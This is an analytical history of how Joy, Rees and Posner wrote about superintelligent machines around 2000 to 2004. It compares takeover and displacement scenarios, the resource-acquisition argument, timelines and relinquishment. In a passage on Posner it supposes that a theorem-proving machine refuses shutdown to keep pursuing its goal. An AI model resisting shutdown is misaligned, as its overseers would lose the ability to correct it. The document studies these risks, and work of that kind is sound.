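# Superintelligent machines in the catastrophe writing of Bill Joy, Martin Rees and Richard Posner, 2000 to 2004

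## Three warnings about intelligent machines, 2000 to 2004

A superintelligence is a machine or other mind that far exceeds human beings in nearly every intellectual ability. In the early 2000s the idea was mostly confined to science fiction and a few researchers in robotics and computing. Between 2000 and 2004 the American computer scientist Bill Joy, the British astronomer Martin Rees and the American judge Richard Posner, all prominent but none a specialist in artificial intelligence, presented it to general readers as one of several ways technology might end or displace humanity. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres's short history of the academic study of human extinction, dates the field's emergence to only the last two decades, so Joy, Rees and Posner wrote at about the time it began.

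Joy, Rees and Posner all faced the practical question of whether people should try to make a superintelligent machine safe by design before first switching it on, regulate the work as governments regulate other hazards, or not build it at all.

### The authors and their texts

The technology magazine *Wired* published Joy's essay, *Why the future doesn't need us*, in April 2000. Joy was cofounder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a computer maker. He had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and had worked on the Java programming language, so readers could hardly dismiss him as an enemy of technology. Joy (2000) wrote that he was not a Luddite and that he hoped for a discussion among people of many backgrounds. He had already raised the subject at two events of the Aspen Institute, a forum for policy debate.

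Machines dominate only the opening of Joy's essay. The middle covers genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which he calls GNR, with four paragraphs on robotics, eight on genetic engineering and about a dozen on nanotechnology. He treats them together because all three could involve self-replication, in which an organism or machine makes copies of itself, so that one accident or misuse can multiply. The long passages on the atomic bomb and on remedies apply to all three technologies.

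Rees was professor of cosmology and astrophysics at Cambridge and held the largely honorary office of Astronomer Royal. His book appeared in 2003 as *Our Final Century* in Britain and *Our Final Hour* in the United States. In a lecture that the New Statesman (2014) printed, he recalled that his publisher deleted the question mark he had put after the title, and he joked that the American publishers changed "Century" to "Hour" because Americans like instant gratification. The American subtitle, which Undark's *On Humanity's Tenuous Future* gives in full, lists terror, error and environmental disaster, but not machines.

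Rees's *Our Final Century* grew out of years of talks to students and other groups on arms control, the environment and the responsibility of scientists. In *Our Fragile Future*, an interview with Vision, Rees admitted that he was no expert in many of the sciences involved and said he had quoted experts where he could. He said he wrote as "a generally concerned scientist". The book covers superintelligent robots alongside genetically modified organisms, self-reproducing nanomachines, environmental disasters and hazards from space. In *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, a review for the *Independent*, Turney (2003) found that biology alarmed Rees most. Rees had publicly bet $1,000 that an accidental or deliberate release of engineered pathogens would kill a million people by 2020. Turney also thought that the later part of the book lost focus as Rees turned to his interests in cosmology and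 extraterrestrial life.

Bostrom (2009), a philosopher who writes on human extinction, reported that Rees, in the book, put the odds that "we shall survive" the century at no better than 50 percent. But Rees told Vision there was a 50 percent chance of a setback to civilisation as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war. He thought it unlikely that everyone would die.

Posner sat on the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit from 1981 and, as the University of Chicago Law School's *Richard A. Posner* records, was its chief judge from 1993 to 2000. He also taught law at Chicago and helped to found the law-and-economics movement, which judges legal rules by their economic effects. Posner (2004), in *Catastrophe*, covered in four chapters what the catastrophic risks are, why people do so little about them, how to evaluate them and how to reduce them. Rosen (2004), in *Risky Business*, reports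 that Posner credited Margaret Atwood's *Oryx and Crake* (2003), a novel about human extinction after bioterrorism and unchecked technology, with inspiring the book. It has 322 pages, and the Complete Review's *Catastrophe* counts 265 pages of text and 706 notes. Stone (2005), in *Anti-Prognostication*, judged the writing clear enough for a reader with no background in economics.

Posner gave little attention to intelligent machines, though he counted artificial intelligence among possible scientific accidents, along with particle accelerators and nanotechnology. The table of contents reproduced by the bookseller Powell's has a section on scientific accidents in the first chapter but no heading on machines, while the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator on Long Island, has two. Parson (2007) explains in the review *The Big One* that Posner quickly set superintelligent machines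 aside because he thought they would need decades of scientific advance to become a real threat. Posner concentrated instead on asteroid impacts, abrupt climate change, bioterrorism and an accelerator accident that might turn the Earth into a small, hyperdense sphere.

Readers have disagreed about how much attention Posner gave to intelligent machines. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, says in a post on Posner that he discussed the subject "at some length". Peter (2005), in *Catastrophe*, a review on his investing blog, was disappointed at how little there was. He guessed that this was because Posner's expertise in law and economics could do little for what Peter regarded as an engineering problem that better laws were unlikely to solve. The table of contents supports Peter's view, and so does Posner's choice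 of topics soon afterwards. Bailey (2005), in *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, reported that Posner went through four catastrophes when he presented the book in Washington in March 2005, and intelligent machines were not among them.

### Ideas they inherited

The mathematician Irving John Good had stated the central argument about superintelligent machines in 1965, in a passage that Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent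 machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

Good assumed that a lead in design skill would keep producing further leads, but the process might level off if each improvement were harder to find than the last.

Good added that the machine would be the last necessary invention only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He did not develop this condition, and according to an extract that Gizmodo published from James Barrat's book on AI, he thought of the event as beneficial.

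Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, disputed the condition in 1993. He popularised the term singularity for the point at which machines of greater than human intelligence arrive and human affairs stop being predictable. In The Decoder's text of *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he praises Good for capturing the essence of the runaway, but objects that such a machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He also doubted that prohibition would work. In a passage that Roanoke College reproduces from Barrat's book, Vinge argued that every advance in automation brings such a compelling economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against it "merely assures that someone else will" make it. The same argument applies to any rule that slows a builder down, not only to outright bans.

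Two books published in 1999 brought this material to a wider public. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for the first reading machine for the blind, published *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. According to Fourmilab's *Books by Kurzweil, Ray*, he argued that computing power at constant cost had grown exponentially for half a century and would keep growing that way, in all likelihood through the whole twenty-first century. Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines and welcomed the prospect. Hans Moravec, a founder of the robotics programme at Carnegie Mellon University, published *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*. He expected robots to succeed humanity.

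### Who had read whom

By Joy's account, he and Kurzweil both spoke in the autumn of 1998 at the Telecosm conference, run by the technology writer George Gilder. Joy was in the hotel bar with John Searle, a philosopher of consciousness at Berkeley, when Kurzweil came over and resumed an argument from a panel that Joy had missed. Kurzweil said that people were going to become robots or fuse with them, and Searle replied that robots could not be conscious. Joy had always regarded such talk as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record of invention, and he left with a partial preprint of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

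One passage in the preprint troubled Joy more than the rest. It describes a society that gradually becomes so dependent on its machines that it can no longer switch them off. The reader learns only on the next page that the author is Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over 17 years and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called the killings criminally insane but "saw some merit in the reasoning". He began handing the passage to friends to watch their reactions. At about the same time he found Moravec's book, which gave him more to show them. He then flew to Los Angeles to consult Danny Hillis, a designer of parallel supercomputers. Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them, which did not reassure Joy.

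Joy drew on Kurzweil and Moravec for his ideas about robots, and on the engineer Eric Drexler for nanotechnology. He also cites the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more. He names neither Good nor Vinge, and Good's idea that machines would design ever better machines is accordingly not central to the essay. Joy feared above all that robots would multiply, although he does imagine a robot that makes "evolved copies of itself".

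Posner encountered Good's idea secondhand, through Kurzweil. MIRI's *Richard Posner on AI Dangers* quotes him as agreeing with Kurzweil that a computer that reaches human-level intelligence "will necessarily roar past it". It also says that Posner "seems to know only of Ray Kurzweil" and was unaware of Good, Moravec, Joy, Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had proposed Friendly AI in 2001, meaning an AI whose motives are designed to remain good for people as it grows more capable.

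MIRI's statement about Joy is plausible but unproven, because it depends on what is absent from Posner's 706 notes and index, and MIRI does not explain how it checked them. Some evidence suggests that Posner read more widely on the far future than MIRI's sentence implies. On pages 148 and 149 he answers David Friedman, an economist who had counted the conversion of humans into nearly immortal "near-gods" as a benefit of rapid scientific advance. Posner replies that such a change might itself be a form of extinction, since we think of early hominids as having died out, not as having become us. Peter, despite his complaints, praised the book's references. But Friedman does not belong to the literature on dangerous machines that MIRI lists, and answering him does not show that Posner knew Joy's essay.

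The links with Rees are harder to establish. Turney's list of the technologies that worried Rees (modified organisms, nanomachines, robots) matches Joy's GNR item for item, and Joy's essay was three years old when Rees's book came out. The match makes it likely that Rees knew the essay, but it does not prove that he drew on it, because both men could have read the books by Drexler and Moravec. Wiener (2005), in *Book Reviews*, set Posner's survey of dangers beside those of Rees and Leslie, and Bostrom later named the same three as the serious recent books on the subject. Those groupings reflect how reviewers and later scholars saw the books, not what Posner had read. Posner's one documented tie to Bostrom's circle came later, when he contributed a chapter, *Public policy towards catastrophe* (Posner, 2008), to a volume that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković.

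### Design, regulation and not building

Joy, Rees and Posner wrote about several dangers and mostly did not discuss machines separately, so comparing their remedies requires definitions that a reader can apply to the wording of a text.

*Pre-emptive design* means building a machine's goals or constraints so that it is safe before it is first switched on, because later correction may be impossible. Evidence of it would be a passage in which the writer asks builders to settle the machine's motives or limits in advance, ideally explaining that there may be no second chance. Good's condition of docility comes close, as does Posner's remark, quoted by MIRI, that robots might turn on their creators "unless carefully programmed". But both writers state a condition for safety without asking anyone to meet it, so their remarks count as recognition of the problem and only weakly as a proposal.

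*Ordinary regulation* covers the usual tools of government: review boards, licences, taxes, liability, treaties and inspection, adjusted with experience. It often goes with the precautionary principle, which holds that lack of proof of harm is no reason to delay protection against serious or irreversible harm. Evidence that a writer favours regulation would be a named agency, a tax, a review procedure or a statement about who must prove what. Posner's book supplies several, including a centre for assessing catastrophic risks and a review of new scientific projects for such risks. Stone points out that Posner offered his policies as hypothetical, for discussion, so they are better evidence of the kind of tool he favoured than of what he wanted enacted at once. Wording can also show doubt about regulation. In a note on nanotechnology, Joy cites an argument that legal liability cannot be a safeguard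 because no developer could ever bear the cost of destroying the biosphere, and he calls the remaining option, government regulation alone, "not a comforting thought".

*Not building the technology* means forgoing it regardless of any safeguards. Joy called this relinquishment. He wanted people to hold back the most dangerous technologies by giving up the search for some of the knowledge behind them. Verbs such as forgo, abandon and relinquish signal this position when their object is the technology itself rather than some misuse of it. A call for caution does not count, because it still allows the technology to be built. Joy himself makes such a call when he asks whether we should not "proceed with great caution".

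Some proposals fall between these categories. Inspection is regulation when inspectors check that permitted work is safe. Joy, however, wanted inspection modelled on the biological weapons treaty, to confirm that nobody was doing the work at all, and that belongs with not building. A delay counts as precaution if proof of safety would end it, and as not building if nothing would end it. Joy also reports Moravec's suggestion that governments pass laws decreeing that the robot industries be "nice". This takes the form of regulation, but it would also be pre-emptive design if the laws bound the builders before the first robot ran, rather than the industries afterwards.

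## What the three authors thought superintelligent machines would do, and when

Joy, Rees and Posner all allowed that machines might one day outthink people, but they disagreed about what would happen next. Joy set out three routes to disaster, two of them in other people's words. Rees described a runaway process in which machines invent better machines, but said he doubted it. Posner imagined robots turning on their makers. A remedy for one of these harms could easily fail to prevent another. For example, careful programming might stop a robot from attacking its owner without stopping an economy of well-behaved robots from pricing people out of food.

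### Dependence on machines

In the passage that troubled Joy, Kaczynski assumes that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people can. Vast, organised systems of machines then do all the work. Kaczynski considers two cases, one in which people let the machines make their own decisions and one in which people keep control of them.

In the first case, Kaczynski expected people to lose control gradually, without handing over power on purpose or having machines seize it. As society became more complex and machines more intelligent, people would leave more and more decisions to machines because the machines' decisions were better. Eventually the decisions needed to keep the system running would be too complicated for people to make intelligently. The machines would then be in effective control, and people could not switch them off because doing so "would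 amount to suicide".

Each handover in this sequence improves results at the time, so nobody has to act foolishly for it to happen. Hillis had counted on people getting used to gradual change, but in Kaczynski's account gradual change is the danger, because people who get used to each step never reach a point where refusing seems sensible.

Depending on machines would not in itself be a catastrophe. Large cities already depend on electricity and pumped water, and could not go a month without them. Harm would follow only if the machines' decisions went against people's interests, and Kaczynski gave no reason to expect that. He wrote only that nobody could guess how such machines would behave. His argument therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that people might lose the power to correct the machines, whether or not they ever needed to.

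Joy wrote that complex systems have many interacting parts, so a change in one place spreads in ways that are hard to predict. The overuse of antibiotics led to resistant and more dangerous bacteria, and attempts to wipe out malarial mosquitoes with DDT produced mosquitoes that tolerated it. Joy had also tried for twenty years to make computers as reliable as he wanted, without success, and he concluded that people tend to overestimate their ability to design things. These examples suggest that unpleasant surprises are likely, but they are weaker evidence of a fatal one, because in each case people could still change what they were doing once they saw the damage.

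In Kaczynski's second case people keep control of the machines, but the average man controls only his own, such as his car and personal computer, while a tiny elite controls the large systems. Because machines do all the work, the elite no longer needs anyone else. A ruthless elite might exterminate the rest of humanity. A humane one might use propaganda or biological techniques to lower the birth rate until the rest died out. "Soft-hearted liberals" might look after everyone so thoroughly that people became domestic animals, perhaps happy but not free. In all these outcomes people do the harm, and the machines contribute by making other people's labour worthless. Joy printed this case in full, but his comments on the passage discuss unintended consequences and not elite rule.

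### Displacement in a market

The second route comes from Moravec, whom Joy quotes at length. Moravec argued by analogy with the mammals of South America. Ten million years ago the isthmus of Panama was under water, and South America had its own marsupials, including pouched equivalents of rats, deer and tigers. When the isthmus rose, placental mammals crossed from the north. Their metabolisms and their reproductive and nervous systems were only slightly more effective, but within a few thousand years they had eliminated almost all the southern marsupials.

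In a completely free market, Moravec wrote, superior robots would affect people in the same way. Robot industries would compete hard with one another for matter, energy and space, and would incidentally push their prices beyond human reach. People unable to afford the necessities of life would be "squeezed out of existence", though no robot in this account attacks anyone or needs any attitude toward people.

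Moravec's claim concerned the price of staying alive. People could still gain from trade with more productive robots, and so always find something to sell, but their wages might be too low to live on. Moravec qualified his claim by noting that markets are not completely free, because governments collect taxes. He thought that taxes on robot labour could support people "in high style", perhaps for a long while. Whether people survive then depends on whether governments can keep collecting taxes from industries far more capable than themselves. This explains why Moravec wanted laws to make those industries "nice", even though he expected the robots to succeed humanity in the end.

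Kaczynski's and Moravec's routes both require machines that are better than people at mental work. If machines made worse decisions than people, nobody would have a reason to leave decisions to them. If robots could not match people at some valuable kind of thinking, people could sell that thinking to pay for food and land. Ordinary commerce is enough for either route, without a machine that has bad intentions or a single very powerful machine.

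### Robots that copy themselves

Joy worried most about self-replication, which he thought set robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines apart from earlier technologies. A bomb explodes once, he wrote, "but one bot can become many, and quickly get out of control". Nuclear weapons had required rare materials, closely guarded information and large facilities, but Joy thought that small groups or individuals could misuse the new technologies with knowledge alone.

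This argument doesn't depend on superior intelligence. Kaczynski's machines have to make better decisions than people, but a replicator only has to find material and copy itself faster than people can destroy it. The essay's clearest illustration is Drexler's, from nanotechnology. Artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the time could crowd out real plants and fill the biosphere with inedible foliage. Tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. The replicators would win as weeds do, and they "might be less inspiring than a single species of crabgrass". Specialists called this the gray goo problem.

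Joy did connect copying with intelligence in the case of robots, writing that once an intelligent robot exists, it is only a small step to a robot species. He gave no argument that the step is small, and the claim needs one. A bacterium contains all the machinery it needs to make another bacterium. A robot would have to obtain refined metals, motors and computer chips, which today come from mines and factories spread over many countries, or learn to make them itself. Copying may therefore demand a good deal of intelligence from robots. Joy's case for uncontrolled replication is strongest for engineered organisms, which already reproduce, and weakest for the robots that gave the essay its title.

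Software is one kind of machine that copies itself easily. Joy had worked on computer networks for 25 years and knew that messages on them can replicate out of control. But he regarded such replication as a nuisance that at worst disables a machine or takes down a network, and he was alarmed only by copying in the physical world. Fifteen years later, however, Rees (2015) supposed in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future* that a very powerful computer might infiltrate the internet and the everyday devices connected to it, and so manipulate the rest of the world. On that view, a machine could do physical damage without robot bodies or a factory to make them.

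### Rees and the machine that invents machines

In June 2004, a year after his book came out, Rees lectured at London's Guildhall on the promise and dangers of science. He described Good's intelligence explosion without naming Good. In *Science in a Complex World*, he credited the idea to "rather flaky futurologists who are normally found in California". In his version, computers take over scientific discovery as well as the design of machines.

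Rees called this "probably science fiction", though he added that nobody could be absolutely sure. His account also stops earlier than Joy's or Posner's. He does not say what happens to people next, and he describes no price mechanism, revolt or accident.

Rees came closer to describing a loss of control when he spoke of technical misadventure "triggering some unintended runaway", but he was referring to biotechnology, robotics and nanotechnology together. He attributed the fear that nobody could control the outcome to other commentators, and named Joy as a vocal one. He thought Joy's worries about computers taking over were "still" rather like science fiction. The overlap between their lists of dangers had made it likely that Rees knew Joy's essay, and this remark shows that he did by 2004.

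The reviews of *Our Final Century* suggest that the book ranked the dangers in much the same way. Turney reported that engineered viruses were closer to reality than the other threats, which included super-intelligent robots. Campbell (2003), in a review also titled *Our Final Century*, placed supercomputers and nanomachines in "the more remote future" and found a "rather dubious comfort" in the book. If the worst happened in the next twenty years, people would never have to worry about a takeover by these machines, because technology would not survive long enough to produce them.

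The ranking follows from the kind of catastrophe Rees had in mind. In an article published with the book, he wrote that there would always be embittered loners and dissident groups, and that one loner could be too many in an interconnected world. He feared a person with a weapon, whereas a superintelligent machine could be dangerous without anyone misusing it.

Rees differed sharply from Joy on whether succession by machines would be a disaster. In *Our final hour*, the American edition of his book, Rees (2003) compared people to the first aquatic creatures that crawled onto land more than three hundred million years ago. However unimpressive those creatures were, he wrote, destroying them would have jeopardized the evolution of land animals. In the same way, he argued, the "post-human potential" is so immense that not even a misanthrope would want human actions to foreclose it. In another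 sentence from the book, quoted in the South China Morning Post, he warned of losing life's "human and post-human future". Rees therefore counted what might come after humanity as part of what a catastrophe would destroy.

In 2003 Rees could equally have used "post-human" to describe altered people, as he mostly did in his interviews, so the fish comparison does not show that he welcomed robots as heirs. He told Vision that targeted drugs, genetic changes over a few generations and electronic brain implants might change human beings, and that these were science fiction then but might not be in fifty years. In the Guildhall lecture he said that any life still present when the Sun dies, six billion years from now, could be as different from us as we are from bacteria, but he did not say whether it would be biological.

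By 2015 Rees had become explicit. In his essay of that year he called humans and all their thoughts "a transient and primitive precursor" of a culture that machines would dominate. He expected machines, not human minds, to understand the world most fully, and he presented this without regret as the long-run direction of evolution. But he also asked whether robots would remain docile or go "rogue", and said that a powerful computer might have goals unrelated to human wishes or treat people as an encumbrance. These views are compatible, because Rees might accept a handover over many generations but not a sudden one that killed living people.

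Joy rejected the handover to machines even if it came slowly. Kurzweil hoped that people would gain near immortality by downloading their consciousness into machines, but Joy doubted that the result would be human in any sense we understand. The robots "would in no sense be our children", he wrote. Posner came nearer to Joy's view in his reply to Friedman about "near-gods", since he thought that a great enough change in people might itself amount to extinction. On Joy's and Posner's views, even a peaceful and prosperous succession could be the catastrophe, whereas on Rees's view the worst outcome is an empty Earth with no successors.

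### Posner's robots

Posner wrote little about the machines. In the sentences that MIRI quotes from *Catastrophe*, he expected robots to match human intelligence and soon afterwards exceed it, because he accepted Kurzweil's claim that a computer would not stop at the human level. People might then be "the twenty-first century's chimpanzees", and the robots might have as little use and regard for them as people have for other primates.

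*Posner's Catastrophes, and Ours* (2006), a hostile review in Mises Daily, which is published by a libertarian institute, reports Posner's fear that superintelligent robots might "kill us, put us in zoos, or enslave us". If they enslaved us, they would use mind control to prevent any revolt, as in the film *The Matrix*. The reviewer noted that Posner blamed science fiction for teaching people to dismiss catastrophes as fiction, while drawing on it heavily himself. The criticism is fair for the *Matrix* passage, which takes the idea of mind control from a film.

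Posner also wrote that a robot does not need to be conscious to be destructive. Searle's objection to Kurzweil, that robots could not be conscious, therefore does not show that robots would be safe. Posner wrote that robots might prove "indiscriminately destructive" unless people programmed them carefully.

### Rebellion or competition for resources

MIRI agrees with much of Posner's account but identifies one major difference between him and later writers. Posner worried that intelligent machines would become self-aware, reconsider their goals and decide they no longer wanted to be "bossed around by a dumber species". Bostrom and Yudkowsky expected danger even without a rebellion. They argued that using all available resources is a convergent instrumental goal, an intermediate aim that serves almost any final aim a powerful machine might have.

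Their argument can start from a machine whose only goal is harmless, such as proving mathematical theorems. More computing hardware, and more electricity to run it, would help the machine prove more theorems, and the goal sets no limit on how much is enough. People need some of the same land, energy and materials to live, and a sufficiently powerful machine could take them while still faithfully following its original goal.

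The argument assumes that the machine is powerful enough to take what it wants and that more resources would always help it reach its goal. A machine that has to sort one set of files, and treats the task as finished once they are in order, has little reason to acquire a power station. MIRI's phrase "almost any" allows for such exceptions.

Compared with this argument, Posner's robot rebellion looks like the weakest part of his account. It requires the machine to acquire motives that nobody gave it, such as a dislike of taking orders from inferiors. Humans have such feelings because of their history as social animals, and in what MIRI reports, Posner gives no reason why a robot would have them too. If, as he says, a machine's destructiveness does not depend on consciousness, he could have dropped the story of robots becoming self-aware and resenting their position without weakening his warning.

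Posner imagined robots refusing orders, and a machine might do this because of its goal rather than out of pride. A theorem-proving machine, for example, might refuse an order to shut down because it could prove nothing afterwards.

The chimpanzee comparison also holds up if read as a statement about indifference. People who clear a forest for farmland want the land and seldom hate the apes that live there. Under the later argument from resources, machines would treat people in much the same way, and Posner's phrase about having "little use and regard" for us fits this well. His claim about consciousness holds up completely, because the argument applies equally to a machine that feels nothing.

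Of the three fates Posner listed, killing remains plausible as a side effect of machines taking resources. Enslavement is harder to explain, since a machine that does everything better than people would not need their labour. Kaczynski had already made this point when he wrote that the masses would become superfluous. Machines would keep people in zoos only if they had a reason to, and most goals would not provide one.

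Moravec's marsupial analogy comes closer to the later argument than anything in Posner. His robot industries compete for matter, energy and space, and people die out because they lose these resources to the robots, much as in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's account. But Moravec's robots win the resources by outbidding people in a market of many competing firms, so a government could intervene with taxes. A single machine that simply took what it needed would leave no transactions to tax. Joy quoted Moravec's passage in *Wired* in 2000, so general readers could find an early version of the resource argument four years before Posner's book. Posner missed it if MIRI is right that he knew neither Joy's work nor Moravec's.

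### When

Joy predicted that by 2030 people would be able to build, in quantity, machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. That is about twenty doublings, or one every eighteen months for thirty years. Chips had improved for decades at the exponential rate known as Moore's law. Joy, who had helped design three microprocessor architectures, believed until 1999 that physical limits would begin to slow this progress in about 2010. Then the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as circuit elements, had become practical, and Joy concluded that the trend could continue for another thirty years.

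Joy then wrote that the advances in computing power "seem to make it possible" to build an intelligent robot by 2030. He offered no comparable forecast for the programs that would make the hardware intelligent, and his remarks on software give reason for doubt. He wrote that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine, because software and hardware were so fragile and so clearly unable to "think". Read strictly, his argument is only that a lack of computing power would no longer be an obstacle by 2030. That forecast rested on news less than a year old, from a field about which Joy had already changed his mind more than once. He had become excited about nanotechnology in the 1980s, and physicists had then persuaded him that it might never work.

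Posner's estimate is looser. MIRI quotes him as writing that robots of human and then greater intelligence may exist "perhaps some day soon (decades, not centuries, hence)". From 2004, that covers almost any year from the 2020s to the end of the century, and his phrase about the twenty-first century's chimpanzees fits the same range. Joy's date of 2030 falls within it, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both men were probably repeating the same extrapolation. Joy took 2030 as the year when machines would be powerful enough to "implement the dreams of Kurzweil and Moravec", and Kurzweil appears to have been Posner's only source on the subject.

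Rees refused to give a date. In the Guildhall lecture he made some predictions up to 2020, such as smaller circuits and elaborate virtual reality, but none about machine intelligence. He explained that the most important innovations are the hardest to foresee because they do not extend existing trends. A 1920s magazine had shown future aeroplanes with wings stacked like Venetian blinds, on the reasoning that if two wings were better than one, more would be better still. In 1930 Lord Birkenhead, a former Lord Chancellor, published a book about the world in 2030. He foresaw embryos growing in flasks but could not imagine a woman as a political leader.

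These examples apply to Joy, though Rees did not aim them at him, because Joy too reached the year 2030 by extrapolating a trend. They weaken Joy's date more than his warning, since someone who cannot predict when a machine will arrive cannot rule out that it will arrive soon. Rees had conceded this when he said that nobody could be absolutely sure the runaway was science fiction.

In 2015 Rees was more willing to discuss timing. He wrote that cautious people, including himself, expected machines to surpass or transform human abilities over "centuries rather than decades", almost exactly the reverse of Posner's phrase. He thought that people who disagreed about AI mostly disagreed about how fast it would develop, not about the direction. Despite this long timescale, he believed that the field already needed guidelines for responsible innovation. Joy expected intelligent machines sooner and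 drew a much more urgent conclusion. He thought that the breakthrough to uncontrolled replication could come suddenly, as the cloning of a mammal had. In 2000, thirty years before he expected intelligent robots, he wrote that the last chance to assert control was "rapidly approaching".

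## Relinquishment: Joy's case for not building the technology

In October 1999, in a talk on joining the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Joy warned that the dangerous technologies of the new century would be small, portable and within reach of small groups. He asked the Academy only for a discussion of what people wanted to become, a question he said science could not settle. The talk was printed as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (Joy, 2000). By April 2000 he was proposing relinquishment, which he presented in *Wired* as the course that remained after he had ruled out the others.

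### The argument in six steps

Joy mixed his argument with autobiography, history and the plots of novels. Without them it runs as follows.

1. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics can produce things that copy themselves.
2. Anyone with the right knowledge could use these technologies destructively, without rare materials or large facilities.
3. Companies develop them for profit and in competition with one another, so development will not slow down by itself.
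4. People cannot escape the danger by leaving Earth.
5. People cannot build defensive shields in time, and the shields would be at least as dangerous as the threat.
6. The only realistic alternative is therefore to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous, by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

Joy argued for relinquishment by ruling out the alternatives, so his argument depends on having considered all of them. He considered two, escape and shields, but at this point in the essay he passed over another, continuing to develop the technologies under strict safeguards. He mentioned safeguards elsewhere without much confidence. Some of Drexler's had come to seem naive to him, and he found no comfort in government regulation alone.

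Joy's reasons for fearing these technologies are also reasons to doubt that anyone could make the world give them up. If a few people with the right knowledge can do the damage, and companies all over the world have reasons to produce that knowledge, then relinquishment would require keeping a very large number of people from seeking it.

### Self-replication and its surroundings

John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, replied to Joy twice. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), they accused him of tunnel vision, meaning that he projected each technology into the future as though nothing else affected it. In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they addressed self-replication and argued that nothing replicates independently of its surroundings.

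One of Brown and Duguid's examples was taxifolia, a seaweed that had spread from aquarium outlet pipes over the sea floor off France and California. Its replication was clearly out of control, but it depended on a suitable niche without predators, and the native seaweeds could not organise against it. People can organise against infections, and have slowed them with hand washing, burial rules and the compulsory reporting of disease, all of which change the surroundings in which a microbe multiplies. A virus that kills too efficiently also destroys the hosts it needs. On machines, they quoted the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, who wrote that artificial self-replicating systems work only in carefully controlled artificial environments.

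They compared Joy with Thomas Malthus, the economist who thought population would grow geometrically while food supply grew arithmetically. By Malthus's reckoning, there would have been 256 times as many people in 2000 as in his own day, but only nine times as much food. Population actually grew about sixfold. Malthus's arithmetic was correct, but he had not allowed for farms becoming far more productive and families in industrial towns becoming smaller.

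This reply works well against robots and nanomachines, which would depend on outside supplies to copy themselves. It works less well against an engineered disease, which would find what it needs in human bodies. Even a virus that does not kill its hosts too quickly can cause an enormous number of deaths. Brown and Duguid allowed for such savage damage and denied only that it was a short step from there to the end of society. Joy rested his case for restricting knowledge on a "clear danger of extinction", so their denial challenges the basis of his argument.

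They were less convincing about intelligent machines. They reported that experts at a conference on humanoid robots at MIT in 2000, asked to rate from zero to five the possibility that robots would eventually displace people, collectively rated it zero, but that was the opinion of one meeting. They also wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way, and that computer science was about as far as ever from matching the language and common sense of a five-year-old. The remarks about learning and language were fair in 2000, but programs now learn from huge quantities of text and converse fluently, so dismissing Joy's robots today requires other reasons. Their observation that futurists tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", taking the first step as proof that all the later ones are easy, has lasted better. Joy does this when he calls the move from an intelligent robot to a robot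 species a "small step".

### Knowledge and commerce

Joy coined the phrase "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" for what he feared. Anyone could copy the knowledge, without having to mine and refine a material such as uranium. He also thought that governments lacked the control over the new technologies that they had held over nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which they had developed largely in their own laboratories. Corporations were developing GNR almost alone, under competitive pressure, and there was "no profit in publicizing the dangers". He attributed this pursuit to people's habits and desires, the economic system and a competitive need to know, rather than to any villain.

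Brown and Duguid thought Joy had overlooked the forces that slow technologies down. In the 1950s futurists predicted a nuclear generator in every home, but protesters, worried neighbours of nuclear plants, regulators and treaties greatly slowed the industry. In 1974 experts still expected some 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but the country ended up with around 100. Genetically modified crops also seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s, until consumers boycotted them, farmers uprooted them and Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds. Commerce slowed the technology too. According to Brown and Duguid, Aventis CropScience earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, a genetically engineered maize, and was losing hundreds of millions because of crops that StarLink had contaminated.

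These cases are a better answer to Joy's claim about commerce than to his claim about knowledge. The public can refuse a power company a site and a licence, and can refuse to buy from a seed company, but it has no similar way to stop somebody making a weapon in a private laboratory. Much of the resistance also gathered force only after something had gone wrong, as at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl or with StarLink. Joy objected to waiting because the first serious accident with a replicator might leave nobody able to learn from it. Neither side had much evidence about that, since no such accident had happened.

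Brown and Duguid did credit Joy with providing one check on the technology he feared. Malthus and H. G. Wells, they wrote, had helped to prevent the futures they prophesied, because their warnings stirred people to act. On this view, Joy's alarm is one of the social forces that he left out. But a warning works this way only if people believe it and know what to do next, and Brown and Duguid complained that Joy had thought little about how to respond.

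### Escape into space and defensive shields

Joy considered escaping by colonising the galaxy with von Neumann probes, spacecraft that travel from star to star and copy themselves on the way. He accepted that people would have to leave in about five billion years, but wrote that they might have to leave by the middle of the twenty-first century if Kurzweil and Moravec were right about the pace of technology. He objected that most people would stay behind and somebody would have to answer for their fate, and that the emigrants would probably take their problems with them or find that the problems had followed. He did not raise a further objection, that a von Neumann probe is itself a self-replicating robot, so the refugees would depend on one of the technologies they were fleeing.

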